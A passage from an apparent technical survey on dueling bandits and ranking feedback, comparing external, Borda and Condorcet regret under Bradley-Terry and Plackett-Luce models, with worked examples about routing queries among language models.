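The best temperature is about 0.42 times the gap, at which the better arm wins about 92% of duels. At much higher temperatures, the information per duel falls in proportion to 1/τ², so ten times the temperature requires a hundred times the data. At low temperatures, it falls exponentially, and the number of duels needed soon becomes impractical. At a temperature of 0.05 times the gap, the worse arm would win about once in 500 million duels. This is why Hajek and colleagues assume that all utilities lie within a fixed range. If one item is far better than all the others, it almost always comes first, and no method can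 estimate how much better it is.

Low noise does, however, make the order of the arms easier to learn. At a temperature of 0.1, one duel almost certainly reveals the better arm, while at a temperature of 10, it takes over a thousand duels to identify it with 95% confidence. Low noise therefore helps a learner that only needs to find the best arm in a stable environment, but hurts one that has to add up gains and losses over rounds with different winners, as external regret requires in the adversarial setting.

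### The information in one ranking

The pairwise results in a ranking of K arms overlap, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent duels. Hajek and colleagues calculate the Fisher information of a ranking when all utilities are equal. To express it in duels, compare the ranking with independent duels spread evenly over all pairs in the set. One choice of the best among m arms provides as much information as 2(m − 1)/m duels. A ranking consists of such choices from K, K − 1, …, 2 arms, so in total it is worth

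2(K − H) duels, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

| Arms in the set | Pairs in the ranking | Value of the full ranking, in duels | Value of the winner alone, in duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 190 | 2.0 |

A full ranking of ten answers is worth about 14 duels, more than the five independent pairs one could extract from it but far fewer than the 45 pairs it contains. If the user names only the best answer, the choice is worth less than two duels, however many answers the service shows. Most of the value of a long ranking is therefore in the order of the answers below the top. Han and Xu also conclude that, for unequal utilities, standard errors shrink as a statistician uses more places of a ranking.

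A ranking of ten answers provides about 1.6 times as much information about the gap between A and B as a single duel between them, and no ranking of equally good arms provides more than twice as much. The ranking is valuable because it provides this information for all 45 pairs at once.

Users must read more answers to produce a longer ranking, so a fairer comparison counts information per answer read. If a duel provides one unit of information, that is 0.5 units per answer, compared with 1.4 for a ranking of ten and almost 2 for a very long ranking. Long rankings are therefore at most four times as efficient as duels when all utilities are equal. Hajek and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 1,024 items, holding the total number of places in the rankings constant. When they shortened the rankings from the full list to pairs, the mean squared error grew roughly fourfold. It grew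 about sixfold when they spread the utilities so that the best item would beat the worst 98% of the time.

The Gumbel account also allows a comparison with numerical feedback, where the user reports the noisy scores themselves instead of only their order. When utilities are equal, a duel retains half of the information that the two scores contain about the difference in utility. A ranking of ten arms retains 79% of the information in their scores about such differences, and a ranking of a hundred retains 96%. Replacing scores with a long ranking therefore loses little information if the arms are close in utility relative to the temperature. If they are far apart, the ranking hardly changes from one user to the next, so it reveals little about the size of the gaps, which the scores still show.

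When utilities are unequal, an exact calculation has to go through the possible orders of the set. Han and Xu found that this required too much computation for horse races with up to 14 runners, since 14 runners can finish in 87 billion orders.

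## When low dueling regret means low external regret, and when it does not

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons have a bound on dueling regret. This bound also limits external regret if the utilities are fixed or if winning probabilities are linear in utility. It may not limit external regret if the utilities change from round to round and winning probabilities are logistic in utility, as in the Plackett-Luce model. In that case, no algorithm that receives one ranking of the current utilities per round can guarantee sublinear external regret.

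### The two regrets side by side

For a learner that plays a set Sₜ of m arms in round t, external regret is

R_ext(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [ uₜ(a) − (1/m) Σ uₜ(b) ].

and Borda regret is

R_Borda(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [ bₜ(a) − (1/m) Σ bₜ(b) ].

The inner sums run over the arms b in Sₜ. Condorcet regret averages the gaps Δ(a\*, b) over the set in the same way. Ailon and colleagues point out that bounds on the average for two arms also apply when the user benefits only from the answer they choose, provided the better answer wins more than half the time.

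The formulas differ only in that one measures regret in utility and the others measure it in winning probability. If a utility difference of 0.1 always changes the winning probability by the same amount, the regrets are proportional. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same drop in utility changes the winning probability less when an arm is already far behind, because its winning probability is already close to zero.

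### Fixed utilities under the Bradley-Terry model

If each arm's utility stays fixed, the arm a\* with the highest utility is the benchmark for every regret measure, and the measures can differ only in the size of the loss. In this case, von Neumann regret equals Condorcet regret, because a\* does best against whatever the learner plays.

Let d be the utility gap between a\* and another arm b. The gap in winning probability is

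Δ(a\*, b) = s(d/τ) − 1/2 = (1 − e^(−d/τ)) / (2(1 + e^(−d/τ))) = ½ tanh(d/(2τ)).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), starts at 0 with a slope of 1 and flattens out towards 1. For positive x the curve bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which gives Δ(a\*, b) ≤ d/(4τ). It also lies above any straight line that joins the origin to a later point on the curve. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, as Liu and colleagues assume, d is at most 2, and the line from d = 0 to d = 2 gives the lower bound in

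d·tanh(1/τ)/4 ≤ Δ(a\*, b) ≤ d/(4τ).

These bounds hold for every arm the learner plays, and no term is negative, so they also hold for the sums. At τ = 1, tanh(1) is about 0.762, so the gap in winning probability lies between 0.19d and 0.25d, and external regret is between 4 and 5.25 times Condorcet regret. For example, for ten models and a million queries, Versatile-DB's limit of 12,650 on Condorcet regret implies a limit of about 66,400 on external regret, or 0.066 per query on a utility scale of width 2.

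The exchange rate varies much more at low temperatures, as the following table shows.

| Utility gap d | Gap in winning probability, τ = 1 | Utility lost per unit of winning probability, τ = 1 | Gap in winning probability, τ = 0.1 | Utility lost per unit of winning probability, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 0.231 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 4.1 | 0.493 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 4.3 | 0.49995 | 2.0 |
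| 2 | 0.381 | 5.25 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of 1.3 at τ = 1 and a factor of 10 at τ = 0.1. This gap does not affect how regret grows with T, so sublinear regret of one kind still implies sublinear regret of the other. But it can change which of two learners has the lower regret. At τ = 0.1, a learner that always plays an arm 0.5 below the best has a Condorcet regret of 0.493 per round. Another learner plays the best arm half the time and an arm 2 below it the other half. Its Condorcet regret is 0.25 per round, yet it loses twice as much utility, 1 per round instead of 0.5.

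The ratio between Borda regret and external regret also depends on the other arms in the pool. At τ = 1, an arm whose utility is d below the best arm's has a Borda score that is lower by K/(K − 1) times an amount between 0.105d and 0.25d. These coefficients are the smallest and largest slopes of the logistic function over the possible utility differences. Copeland regret ignores margins, so it has no upper limit proportional to d.

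The argument does not need fixed utilities. If utilities change but the same arm is best in every round, d is never negative and the bounds still hold in each round. The argument fails when the benchmark arm is better in some rounds and worse in others. The inequalities reverse when d is negative, so when the sum contains terms of both signs, they no longer bound one regret in terms of the other.

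### A linear link

Mixed signs do no harm if the exchange rate is constant. Ailon and colleagues' linear link has this property. It sets Pₜ(i,j) = (1 + uₜ(i) − uₜ(j))/2, with utilities between 0 and 1. Let Uₜ be the total utility of all K arms in round t. The differences uₜ(i) − uₜ(j) add up to K uₜ(i) − Uₜ over all opponents j, so the Borda score of arm i is

bₜ(i) = 1/2 + [ K uₜ(i) − Uₜ ] / (2(K − 1)).

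When we subtract the scores of two arms, Uₜ cancels:

bₜ(a) − bₜ(b) = K/(2(K − 1)) · [ uₜ(a) − uₜ(b) ].

The factor is the same for every pair and every round. The arm with the highest total utility is therefore also the Borda winner in hindsight, and

R_Borda(T) = K/(2(K − 1)) · R_ext(T)

for any sequence of utilities. The factor is 1 for two arms, 0.75 for three and 0.56 for ten. In the first worked example of external regret, with three models and four queries, the service had a regret of 0.43. Under the linear link, model B has a total Borda score of 2.35 and the service has 2.0275. The difference is 0.3225, which is 0.75 × 0.43.

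*A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015) gives a natural interpretation of the linear link for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose each answer either solves the user's problem or fails, independently of the other, and its utility is the chance that it succeeds. The user picks the answer that works, and tosses a coin if both work or both fail. Answer i then beats answer j with probability exactly (1 + u(i) − u(j))/2. This model could describe a user who runs two pieces of code to see which one passes a test, but it is less suited to a choice between two essays.

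Under the linear link, a learner that sees only comparisons can achieve external regret that grows at the same rate as an ordinary bandit's. Strong regret against any fixed arm is half the external regret against that arm, so Versatile-DB loses at most 25,300 units of utility over a million queries with ten models. The T^(2/3) lower bound for Borda regret does not apply, because it requires arms that tie with each other but perform differently against bad arms. Under the linear link, tied arms have equal utility and so perform equally well against any other arm.

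Gajane and colleagues reach a bound of order √(KT ln K) with a single set of weights. Their algorithm, REX3, draws two arms from the same distribution, raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's. Each update divides the result of the duel by twice the probability of drawing the arm being updated. On average, this gives the arm's utility minus the expected utility of the learner's strategy, which is the learner's regret against that arm in the round.

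Saha and colleagues object that the analysis of REX3 assumes feedback equal to the utility difference itself, which makes the problem much closer to an ordinary bandit. This matters less under the linear link, because wins and losses still give the right estimate of that difference on average. If the learner scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the average score in a duel between i and j is uₜ(i) − uₜ(j). Under a logistic link, the same scoring gives a biased estimate of the difference.

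### Two worlds with the same rankings

Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this difference, no learner can guarantee low external regret when utilities can change freely. Their Theorem 5.1 states that for any temperature up to 0.1 and any learner, there is a sequence of utilities on which expected external regret grows linearly, even if the learner sees a ranking of all the arms in every round.

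The proof needs only two arms, A and B. A's utility is drawn independently in each round, B's utility is always 0, and the temperature is 0.1. There are two possible worlds.

| | Utility of A | Share of rounds | Probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, bad rounds | −0.5 | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 | 0.007 |
| World 1, good rounds | 0.15 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 0.818 |
| World 1, average | −0.05 | | 0.568 |
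| World 2, bad rounds | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.450 |
| World 2, good rounds | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.731 |
| World 2, average | 0.030 | | 0.568 |

World 1 could be a routing service where model A answers most queries slightly better than model B and the rest much worse. The much worse answers outweigh the slightly better ones, so B is better overall. A is better overall in world 2, but it wins about 57% of duels in both worlds.

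This happens because the logistic function compresses large differences. In world 1, A's utility deficit in a bad round is 3.3 times its lead in a good one. But A's winning probability is 0.493 below one half in a bad round and 0.318 above it in a good one, a ratio of only 1.6. Since good rounds are more than twice as common as bad ones, A wins more often than it loses, even though its average utility is lower.

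| Regret per round | World 1: external | World 1: Borda | World 2: external | World 2: Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.136 | 0.030 | 0.136 |

Always playing A therefore has zero Borda regret in both worlds, but it loses 500 units of utility over 10,000 rounds of world 1. Conversely, a learner that always plays B in world 1 has no external regret but a Borda regret of about 1,360 over the same period. A is also the better choice under Condorcet and von Neumann regret, since it wins more than half of its duels on average.

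Every learner loses at least about 0.019 per round in at least one of the two worlds, or about 19,000 units over a million rounds. A learner's choices depend only on its own randomness and the rankings so far. The rankings have the same probabilities in both worlds in every round, so the learner plays A in the same expected share p of places in both. It loses at least 0.05p per round in world 1, where it should play B, and at least 0.0304(1 − p) in world 2, where it should play A. The first bound rises with p and the second falls. They are equal at p ≈ 0.38, where both are about 0.019, and any other p makes one of them larger.

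This loss is an average over the random draws of A's utility, so at least one sequence of utilities must be at least that bad for the learner. This proves the theorem for sequences that an adversary fixes in advance. More data would not help, because even with the exact figure of 57%, the learner could not tell the worlds apart. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) isolates this kind of loss for language models by giving the learner unlimited noiseless comparisons.

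A similar example exists for any symmetric link that is not linear, so neither the low temperature nor the logistic function is essential. Let f(d) be the amount by which an arm's winning probability exceeds one half when it is ahead by d. If the link is not linear, there are two leads, x and y, for which f(x)/x differs from f(y)/y. Suppose A is behind B by x in some rounds and ahead by y in the others, in proportions that make it win exactly half its duels on average. Its average utility then differs from B's. If A is instead ahead by x and behind by y in the same proportions, it still wins half its duels on average, but its average advantage has the opposite sign.

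At τ = 1, for instance, A could be 2 behind in 36% of rounds and 0.9 ahead in the other 64%, which puts it 0.134 behind per round on average. In the mirror image, A is ahead by the same average amount, so every learner has an external regret of at least 0.067 per round in one of the two cases. With fixed utilities at the same temperature, by contrast, external regret was never more than 5.25 times Condorcet regret.

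*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about averages over people. Unless the link is linear, winning probabilities cannot reliably identify the response with the higher average utility, even if there are only two responses. The linear link is special because a single coin toss gives an unbiased estimate of the coin's probability of heads, and of any linear function of that probability, but of no other function of it. A learner that gets one duel per round can therefore estimate the sum of winning probabilities without bias, but it can do the same for utility differences only if they are linear in those probabilities.

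### The assumptions behind the result

The argument has five premises.

1. The learner sees one ranking per round, so it observes the outcome of a duel and never the probability.
2. The ranking depends only on the utilities of the current round. Over time, it reveals the average winning probability.
3. The link is not linear, so this average does not determine the average difference in utility.
4. Utilities may change freely and the rounds look alike to the learner. It has no way to group similar rounds and estimate their utilities separately.
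5. The goal is total utility, so a learner that cannot identify the better arm pays for it in every round.

Dropping any one of these can be enough to separate the two worlds or to make the difference between them irrelevant.

| Assumption dropped | Replacement | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking and nothing else | Numerical ratings of the difference | Average rating of −0.05 in world 1 and 0.03 in world 2 |
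| One ranking and nothing else | Two independent duels under the same utilities | A wins both in 46% of rounds in world 1 and 34% in world 2 |
| Ranking by current utility | Ranking by average utility so far | A eventually wins about 38% of duels in world 1 and 58% in world 2 |
| Non-linear link | Linear link | A wins 47.5% of duels in world 1 and 51.5% in world 2 |
| Free change | Slow change | Recent rounds show the current difference |
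| Rounds that look alike | Visible type of query | In world 1 A wins 0.7% of one type and 82% of the other, in world 2 45% and 73% |
| Utility as the goal | Borda or Condorcet regret | Always playing A is optimal in both worlds |

Liu and colleagues take two of these approaches. The first requires the total change in utilities to grow more slowly than T. World 1 violates this condition because A's utility changes by 0.28 per round on average, so the total change grows in proportion to T. The second assumes that users remember past rounds and rank arms by their average utility so far. This assumption suits a long-standing customer better than a stream of strangers who each rank once and leave.

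Asking for more than one comparison is attractive because it keeps the format that people find easy. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, for populations of annotators and under suitable conditions on the utilities, two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three answers, are enough to recover how strongly people prefer one answer to another. They also mention that the time a person takes to decide can indicate the strength of a preference without extra questions. The 46% and 34% in the table depend on the noise being independent between comparisons, but someone who compares the same two answers twice in a row will probably repeat the first choice.

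Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected more than comparisons. They asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, and gathered more than 25,000 judgements. The annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. With enough data, a model trained to predict these amounts identifies the best language model for any preferences, provided that utility is proportional to money. Rewards trained on the amounts also predicted new amounts with a 56% lower mean squared error than rewards trained on comparisons, but this test favours them because they were trained on the kind of data they had to predict. The amounts were also hypothetical, and annotators used different scales, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation.

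### What low dueling regret still guarantees

A learner with low dueling regret cannot do arbitrarily badly in utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove this for averages over users by bounding the logistic curve between two straight lines, much like the bounds for fixed utilities above. Their inequality also applies to rounds. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, then for any arms a and b,

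Pₜ(a,b) − 1/2 ≥ ½ tanh(1/(2τ)) · uₜ(a) − (1/(4τ)) · uₜ(b).

Let a be the arm with the highest total utility and b the arm the learner plays, and add up the rounds. If von Neumann regret is sublinear, the left side adds up to at most a sublinear amount. The learner's total utility is therefore at least

2τ tanh(1/(2τ))

times that of the best fixed arm, apart from a sublinear term. This fraction is 92% at τ = 1, 76% at τ = 0.5 and 20% at τ = 0.1. Versatile-DB achieves it for any sequence of utilities, because its bound on von Neumann regret holds for any sequence of preference matrices.

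For a learner with sublinear Borda regret, the guaranteed fraction is the square of this fraction, which is 85% at τ = 1 and 4% at τ = 0.1. It is squared because the proof has to use the straight-line bounds twice, once to compare the learner with the average opponent and once to compare the best arm with that opponent. In Gölz and colleagues' setting, where each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a larger fraction than the von Neumann winner does when there are many options. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, but a learner that minimises von Neumann regret limits it as well as any method can.

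These are worst cases. If we add 0.5 to all utilities in world 1 to make them positive, A averages 0.45 and B 0.5, so always playing A earns 90% of the best total. A weakness of such guarantees is that the fraction, unlike external regret, changes when we add a constant to all utilities, so its meaning depends on where the scale's zero lies.

### Choosing between the two goals

Whitfill and Slocum argue for utility with an example of two models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other model gives slightly better answers to the remaining two prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although almost anyone would prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model does not solve the problem, because people would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake about as reliably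 as one without dangerous advice.

Such trade-offs occur in ordinary training. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model on comparisons and tracked 100 held-out examples, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A method that counts each comparison equally has no information about whether the improvements were worth more than the declines.

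Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that the goal should be to win comparisons. They require any measure of a model's quality to meet two conditions. For a single query with two given answers, it must rise with the probability that the model's answer wins. For a mixture of queries, answers or opponents, it must weight each by how often it occurs. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both conditions, namely the average of h(P), where P is the probability of winning and h is any increasing function.

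In this family, h(P) = P gives the ordinary win rate, which is the Borda score when opponents are drawn uniformly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, h(P) = ln(P/(1 − P)), the inverse of the logistic function, gives the average utility difference divided by the temperature. In world 1, A beats B by the first measure, 0.568 to 0.432, but loses by the second, with an average of −0.5. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley-Terry model all choices of h lead to the same optimum. This is true of a model that can give every query its best answer, but a service that has to use one model for all queries must weigh some queries against others, and then the choice of h matters. Their theorem therefore does not show whether to optimize for utility or for winning comparisons.

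Two better arguments support counting wins. First, adding utilities makes sense only if a unit means the same in every round. When the rounds come from different users, someone has to decide that one user's loss of 0.5 outweighs another's gain of 0.15, whereas counting wins gives their preferences equal weight. Second, the service can check its win rate at any time by running more duels, but no number of single duels would reveal its external regret in the two-world example.

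For a routing service, whether low dueling regret means low external regret depends largely on how much the stakes vary between queries. If most queries are casual requests of similar importance, the win rate is a reasonable substitute for utility and far easier to measure. But if a small share of them concern medication doses, a service with no dueling regret may keep using the more dangerous model, so it needs some feedback on how serious the errors are.

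## What external regret can be achieved from rankings alone

A learner that sees only rankings can achieve sublinear external regret, but only under conditions that numerical feedback does not require. If users rank arms by current utility, the utilities must change slowly. If users rank all the arms by average utility so far, the utilities may change freely, provided the rankings contain some noise. In both cases the known guarantees are weaker than those for numerical feedback.

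### Rankings by current and by average utility

Liu and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model for both kinds of ranking, changing only the utilities in the formula. One-time visitors rank by current utility, and long-term subscribers rank by average utility.

Suppose model A has averaged 0.6 over 99 queries and model B has averaged 0.5. On the next query, A's answer is worth 0 and B's is worth 1. A visitor who sees only these two answers will probably put B first. A's average falls to 0.594 and B's rises to 0.505, so the subscriber will probably still put A first.

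Average-utility rankings have an advantage for a learner that wants low external regret, because the best fixed arm in hindsight is the one with the highest average utility. The subscriber's rankings order the arms by this average. With the visitors' rankings, the learner can work out the average only if it can reconstruct each round's utilities and add them up.

### Noiseless rankings of past rewards

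The simplest case to analyse is a noiseless ranking by average utility. In *Bandits with Ranking Feedback*, Maran, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) study a learner that plays one arm per round and then sees all the arms ranked by their average reward per play so far. They mention advertising platforms that bid on behalf of advertisers. Such a platform can count clicks, but advertisers prefer not to disclose how much revenue a campaign brings in.

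In the stochastic setting, an ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB1 has regret of order log T. Maran and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this from rankings. Suppose arm A always earns 1 and arm B always earns 0. A learner with logarithmic regret can play B only about log T times. Suppose instead that A earns 1 half the time and B does so slightly more often. If B is unlucky at the start, its average can stay below A's through all of those log T plays. The learner then sees the same rankings as in the first case, so it plays B just as rarely. When the arms are close, the probability of this decreases only as a small negative power of T, while the resulting loss is proportional to T. With numerical rewards, the learner would have seen that the two averages were close and that B needed more plays.

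In round t, the DREE algorithm plays any arm that it has played fewer than (ln t)^(1+δ) times, for a chosen δ > 0. If there is no such arm, it plays the arm at the top of the ranking. With δ = 1, this forces only about 190 plays of each arm in a million rounds. For fixed gaps between the arms' means, regret grows slightly faster than log T, and a smaller δ brings the growth as close to logarithmic as desired.

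However, the constants are a serious problem. For an arm whose mean is Δ below the best, the bound contains the factor exp((2/Δ²)^(1/δ)). With δ = 1, this is about 3,000 for a gap of 0.5 and about 7 × 10^86 for a gap of 0.1. A better analysis would not remove the difficulty, because Maran and colleagues show that if regret for fixed gaps grows more slowly than every power of T, the constant must grow faster than every power of 1/Δ.

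This creates a conflict between low regret for fixed gaps and low worst-case regret over all gaps, which ordinary bandits do not have. In an ordinary bandit, a bound of (ln T)/Δ for fixed gaps also limits the worst-case regret, because an arm with gap Δ adds at most ΔT to the regret, and the smaller of these two amounts never exceeds √(T ln T). With rankings, an algorithm whose regret grows like T^α for fixed gaps must have worst-case regret of at least about T^(1−2α). An algorithm with nearly logarithmic regret for fixed gaps, such as DREE, therefore has nearly linear worst-case regret, and one with worst-case regret of order √T must have regret of at least order T^(1/4) for fixed gaps.

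For the worst case, Maran and colleagues offer a different algorithm, R-LPE, which plays all remaining arms equally often and checks the whole history of rankings at a few points. After n plays of each arm, it keeps an arm only if that arm has ranked above each of the others at least n²/T times, counting only rounds in which all of them had the same number of plays. With T = 1,000,000 rounds, an arm needs to have ranked above each of the others at least 100 times after 10,000 plays, and at least 10,000 times after 100,000 plays. An arm that leads even occasionally survives the early checks, which protects good arms that start badly.

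If the rewards have normal noise, the regret of R-LPE is at most 62K⁴(ln T)²√T. This matches the rate for an ordinary bandit up to logarithmic factors, but the constant is so large that, even with two arms, the bound falls below T only after about 500 billion rounds. The algorithm does much better in practice. In simulations with 200,000 rounds, it had lower regret than DREE when four arms had means between 0.9 and 1.15, but DREE with little forced exploration did better when the smallest gap was at least 0.25.

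In the adversarial setting, no algorithm has sublinear regret with these rankings. Suppose A earns slightly more than B in the first quarter of the rounds, and B earns 1 and A nothing in the second quarter. A learner with low regret has to play mostly A in the first quarter, because the rankings give it no reason to expect B to improve, and mostly B in the second. In the second half, B either continues to earn 1 or drops to 0 while A jumps to 10. If B drops and the learner keeps playing it, B's average falls from 1 to 1/3 by the end, which is still above A's. The learner would have to play A for nearly 1% of all rounds before the ranking changed, and if B is in fact still earning 1, it loses reward proportional to T by doing so.

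### Estimating utilities from noisy rankings

Liu and colleagues use the noise in the rankings to estimate the utilities and pass the estimates to a standard algorithm. Their estimator uses the w most recent rankings and requires knowing the temperature.

1. Choose one arm as the reference and set its utility to 0 in every round. This does not affect external regret.
2. For another arm a, take each ranking in the window that contains both a and the reference, and record 1 if a is higher and 0 if it is lower. If the set contains several copies of either arm, record the share of pairs in which a is higher.
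3. Average the recorded values to get an estimated probability x that a beats the reference.
4. Invert the logistic function. The estimated utility of a is τ ln(x/(1 − x)), cut off at −1 and 1.
5. Do the same for every other arm, and give the estimates to an algorithm for full-information feedback, such as multiplicative weights.

Step 2 works because a Plackett-Luce ranking orders each pair of arms with its Bradley-Terry probability, whatever other arms are in the set. Liu and colleagues extend this property to sets with repeated arms.

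Suppose τ = 1 and model A ranks above the reference in 62 of the last 100 rankings. Its estimated utility is ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49, with a standard error of about 0.2. At τ = 0.1, the same method works badly for an arm whose utility is 0.5. This arm loses to the reference only about once in 150 rankings, so in about half of all windows of 100 rankings it never loses and the estimate is 1. If it loses once, the estimate is 0.46.

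Their error bound covers all K arms at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate is wrong by more than

[ τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)² / p ] · √( ln(4K/δ) / w ) + D,

where D is the total change in utilities within the window and p is the lowest probability with which an arm appears in a round's set. If users rank all the arms, p = 1.

The square root is the usual sampling error of an average over w rounds. The factor in front of it converts an error in winning probability into an error in utility, and it is large where the logistic curve is flat. It equals about 14 at τ = 1, 35 at τ = 0.5 and 48.5 million at τ = 0.1. It also grows as τ becomes large.

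These factors make low temperatures look worse than they are, because the proof uses a lower bound on the slope of the logistic curve that is too small by a factor of e^(1/τ). The table below compares the published factor with the one the true minimum slope gives, and shows how many rankings each would require for an error of at most 0.1 with ten arms, 95% confidence and constant utilities.

| Temperature | Published factor | Factor from exact slope | Rankings needed, published | Rankings needed, exact slope |
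|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 40 | 1.3 million | 1.1 million |
| 1 | 14 | 5.1 | 128,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 4.8 | 828,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 48.5 million | 2,200 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 3.2 billion |

Even with the exact slope, a temperature of 0.1 is impractical for arms that may differ by the full range. The estimator also discards data. Of the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten arms, it uses only the 9 that include the reference.

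### Slow change and current-utility rankings

When users rank by current utility, a longer window reduces the sampling error but includes older rankings, which reflect utilities that may have changed. Let w be the number of rounds in the window, and let V be the total change in utilities over all T rounds, measured as the sum of the distances between successive utility vectors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sampling error adds up to about T/√w over the whole run, and the error from older rankings adds up to about wV. The two are equal when w = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

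If users rank all the arms, external regret is therefore at most the regret of the standard algorithm on the estimated utilities, plus a term of order

V^(1/3) T^(2/3),

up to logarithms. Any algorithm with sublinear regret under full-information feedback can serve as the standard algorithm, so the total is sublinear whenever V is. In the earlier two-world example, V grows in proportion to T, so the bound gives no guarantee.

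If users rank only the arms shown to them, the learner must sometimes show arms that look bad to keep their estimates current. Liu and colleagues have the learner draw each place from the standard algorithm's strategy with probability 1 − γ and uniformly from all arms with probability γ. Less exploration makes p smaller and the estimates worse. Choosing γ = (V/T)^(1/5) and a window of order (T/V)^(4/5) balances the cost of exploration against both kinds of error, and the added term becomes

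V^(1/5) T^(4/5),

again up to logarithms.

Suppose V is 1,000 over a million queries, which is enough for a single model's utility to swing from one end of the scale to the other about 500 times. Without constants, the added terms are 100,000 and 251,000, or 0.10 and 0.25 per query on a scale of width 2. With constants, the guarantees are of no practical use at this size. For ten arms, τ = 1 and V = √T, the full-ranking bound falls below the largest possible regret, 2T, only after about ten billion rounds. The other bound has a constant factor proportional to (K/m)⁴, where m is the number of arms shown. For ten arms shown in pairs, this factor alone is 40,000. These results establish which conditions allow learning, but a service can't use them to work out how many queries it needs.

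The learner must also choose the window and the exploration rate to suit V. A service could hardly know in advance how much its users' preferences will change, so it would have to guess these settings or tune them on past data.

### Average-utility rankings of all the arms

Average utilities change slowly even when current utilities change quickly. In round t, the new utility has a weight of 1/t in the average, so an arm's average can move by at most 2/t. After 10,000 rounds, that is 0.0002, even if the arm's utility jumps from −1 to 1. The estimator can therefore use a long window without any limit on V.

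The learner also doesn't need to know the utilities from each individual round. Multiplicative weights computes its strategy from each arm's total utility, which after t rounds is t times the arm's average. Liu and colleagues run the standard algorithm as if every past round had produced the current estimates of these averages.

Multiplying by t also multiplies the error, so if an estimated average is wrong by 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, the total is wrong by 100. The standard algorithm must therefore react weakly to changes in the totals. Multiplicative weights does so if its learning rate η is small, and the errors then add a term of order ηT^(5/3) to its regret, up to logarithms. A small η also makes the algorithm slow to leave bad arms, which adds a term of order 1/η. The best choice is η = T^(−5/6), which balances the two terms and gives regret of order T^(5/6). This is well above the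 √T of an ordinary learner, but it holds for any sequence of utilities, including both worlds of the earlier example.

The guarantee needs a temperature that does not shrink as T grows. Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.3 that, with almost no noise, regret is at least of order T/log T for some sequence of at least T rounds, even if the learner sees a ranking of all the arms in every round.

The construction has two arms, and A starts with a total lead of 0.5. The adversary chooses a number k. A earns 1 per round and B earns nothing for 2^k − 1 rounds, then B earns 1 per round and A earns nothing for the next 2^k rounds. B's total overtakes A's only in the last of these rounds. A noiseless ranking puts A first until then, so the learner can't tell when B started to earn. If it plays B early, it loses when k is large, and if it stays with A for a long time, it loses when k is small. The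 learner also can't simply wait for B's turn, because in another sequence A earns throughout.

Whatever the learner does, its average utility on at least one sequence is below 1/2 by an amount of order 1/log T. The adversary uses that sequence, then swaps the roles of the arms and starts again. Over the whole run, each arm's average utility is about 1/2, so the learner's shortfall is regret. For a million rounds, the average regret is about 0.024.

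If the rankings were noisy, the learner could detect the lead shrinking, because B would come first more and more often. The proof therefore requires a temperature of at most about 1/(T log T), since the averages may differ by as little as 0.5/T. For a million rounds, the proof needs a temperature below about 2 × 10⁻⁸, at which rankings would be far more consistent than one could expect from a person.

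### Average-utility rankings of the arms shown

A subscriber who has seen only some of the answers can average only over those. Suppose a model was good in spring and poor in summer, and the service showed it mostly in spring. The subscriber's average will be too high, even without noise, and so will the learner's estimate of the model's total utility.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by dividing the rounds into long blocks. At the end of each block, the learner multiplies the arm's estimated average utility by the number of times it has shown the arm, which gives an estimated total. It subtracts the total from the end of the previous block and divides by the number of times it showed the arm in between. The result is the arm's average utility over its appearances in that block. The learner then weights every block equally, however often the arm appeared in it.

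Subtracting two large totals magnifies their errors, though less so with longer blocks. But the method also assumes that the rounds in which the arm appears are typical of the whole block, and this assumption fails if the arm's utility changes much within the block. The guarantee therefore requires V to grow no faster than T^q for some q below 1/3. With the best learning rate, regret is of order T^(23/24 + q/8), up to logarithms. Even if the utilities hardly change, halving the average regret takes about 17 million times as many rounds.

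Some limit on change is needed at low temperatures because every learner has linear regret on some sequence when the temperature is of order 1/log T or less (Theorem 5.4). This strengthens the adversarial result of Maran and colleagues, which assumes noiseless rankings. The proof of Theorem 5.4 uses one arm per round and two cases that differ only in the second half of the rounds.

| Rounds | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 2: A | Case 2: B |
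|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second quarter | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second half | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

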